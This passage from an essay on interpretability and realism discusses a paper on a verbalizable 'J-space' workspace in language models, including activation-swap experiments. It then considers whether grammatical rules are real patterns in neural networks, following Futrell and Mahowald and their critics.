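Here $h$ is the vector in the residual stream, $t$ is the token where the change occurs and $t'$ is that token or a later one. Combining this matrix with the model's last step, which turns vectors into logits, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that extends along the direction for "Spanish" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "Spanish" at some point. The workspace, which the paper calls the J-space, consists of all activations that are combinations of a few of these directions.

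*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage. When asked, the model said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", and named the franc as the currency before the euro. Yet it continued the passage in Spanish. In another experiment, the researchers suppressed the strongest contents of the J-space altogether. The model kept most of its basic abilities but did worse on tasks that require flexible reasoning.

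Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the neuroscientific theory with others, point out that it predicts special neurons with long connections. The J-space has no neurons of its own. It is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else, and it accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. A component realist who requires a part to have its own place in the architecture would therefore not count the J-space as a part.

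The label view can explain some of this but not all. The vocabulary has more tokens than the layer has dimensions, so there is more than one way to divide an activation into these directions, and Gurnee and colleagues say that the number of directions they allow at once is somewhat arbitrary. The boundary of the J-space therefore comes partly from their formula. But they chose its directions only for their connection with what the model might say, and then found that silent reasoning depended on them too. If the J-space were only a label for "things the model could say", there would be no reason to expect that. The formula selects directions with broad effects on later output, so their wide influence on later layers is partly built in. It is harder to explain this way why earlier parts of the network also write to them unusually broadly.

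The account also led to a prediction that nobody would have made from the weights. If the model reasons with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruptions. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved in conversations without interruptions. When they removed the new contents from the J-space, most of the improvement disappeared.

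Whether the J-space passes the prediction test depends on what one wants to predict. Its state helps a good deal in predicting how the model will answer a question about the language, but hardly at all in predicting which language it will write in next. The swap shows only that changing the contents of the J-space can change an answer. To show that the rest of the activation adds nothing, researchers would have to keep those contents fixed, vary the other 90% or more, and get the same answers. A finding in the commentary makes that result more plausible. When the evidence in a prompt was ambiguous, early layers reflected the ambiguity, but in later layers the J-space quickly settled on one possibility. A state that nearly always settles on one possibility is easier to summarise without loss than one that can take any value in between.

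### Grammar without a grammar circuit

Linguists describe sentences by their structure, and a model can respect that structure without having a circuit for it. To turn "The dog that can bark is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the verb of the main clause and say "Is the dog that can bark hungry?" Moving the first auxiliary verb instead would give "Can the dog that bark is hungry?" Futrell and Mahowald recall in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that earlier networks trained on this task learned the wrong rule, which depends on word order, while more recent ones trained on the same sentences with a more realistic objective learned the structural rule.

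The two rules agree on simple sentences and differ on ones like this, so distinguishing them requires new sentences. A description in terms of clauses then predicts what the model does with words it has not seen in that arrangement, as the prediction test requires. The predictions are imperfect because, as Futrell and Mahowald accept, models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and do not always generalise as people do.

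Futrell and Mahowald think a rule of grammar can be real in the same way a belief can. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though they may never have thought about it, and probably nothing in their heads corresponds to that belief in particular. Futrell and Mahowald say that anyone who demands a circuit that carries out the rule exactly and without loss will not find one in a large network or in a brain.

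Futrell and Mahowald report that Nefdt and Ladyman, two philosophers who commented on their work, asked whether the pattern is in the language or in the head. If it is in the sentences people produce, a neural network that imitates those sentences well will reproduce it, and the network's grammatical output is little evidence of how it works inside. Nefdt and Ladyman also thought the comparison with the Game of Life was the wrong way round, because there a simple rule produces complicated patterns. Futrell and Mahowald see language as a complicated process that a simpler theory can describe, and answer that beliefs are the better comparison.

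Another commentator, the philosopher Raphaël Millière, is sympathetic to treating grammar as a real pattern but thinks Futrell and Mahowald expect too little from interpretability. He hopes researchers can work out in detail which algorithms a model uses for linguistic tasks. Futrell and Mahowald want the same research but doubt that it will pick out one algorithm as the real one. This disagreement matters more to component realists than to pattern realists. If researchers find only a patchwork of partial mechanisms, a pattern realist can still say that the model has a grammar, but a component realist would have to say that it merely behaves as if it did.

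Some evidence already goes beyond behaviour. In "What did Mary buy?", the word "what" stands for the thing Mary bought but comes at the start of the sentence, leaving a gap after the verb. "The book that Mary bought" has a similar gap. Futrell and Mahowald cite Boguraev and colleagues (2025), who intervened on parts of a language model and found that constructions of this kind share structure inside it. If "grammar" were only a name for similar results from unrelated mechanisms, we would not expect interventions to reveal anything in common. The shared mechanism may still differ from the rule in a linguist's textbook.
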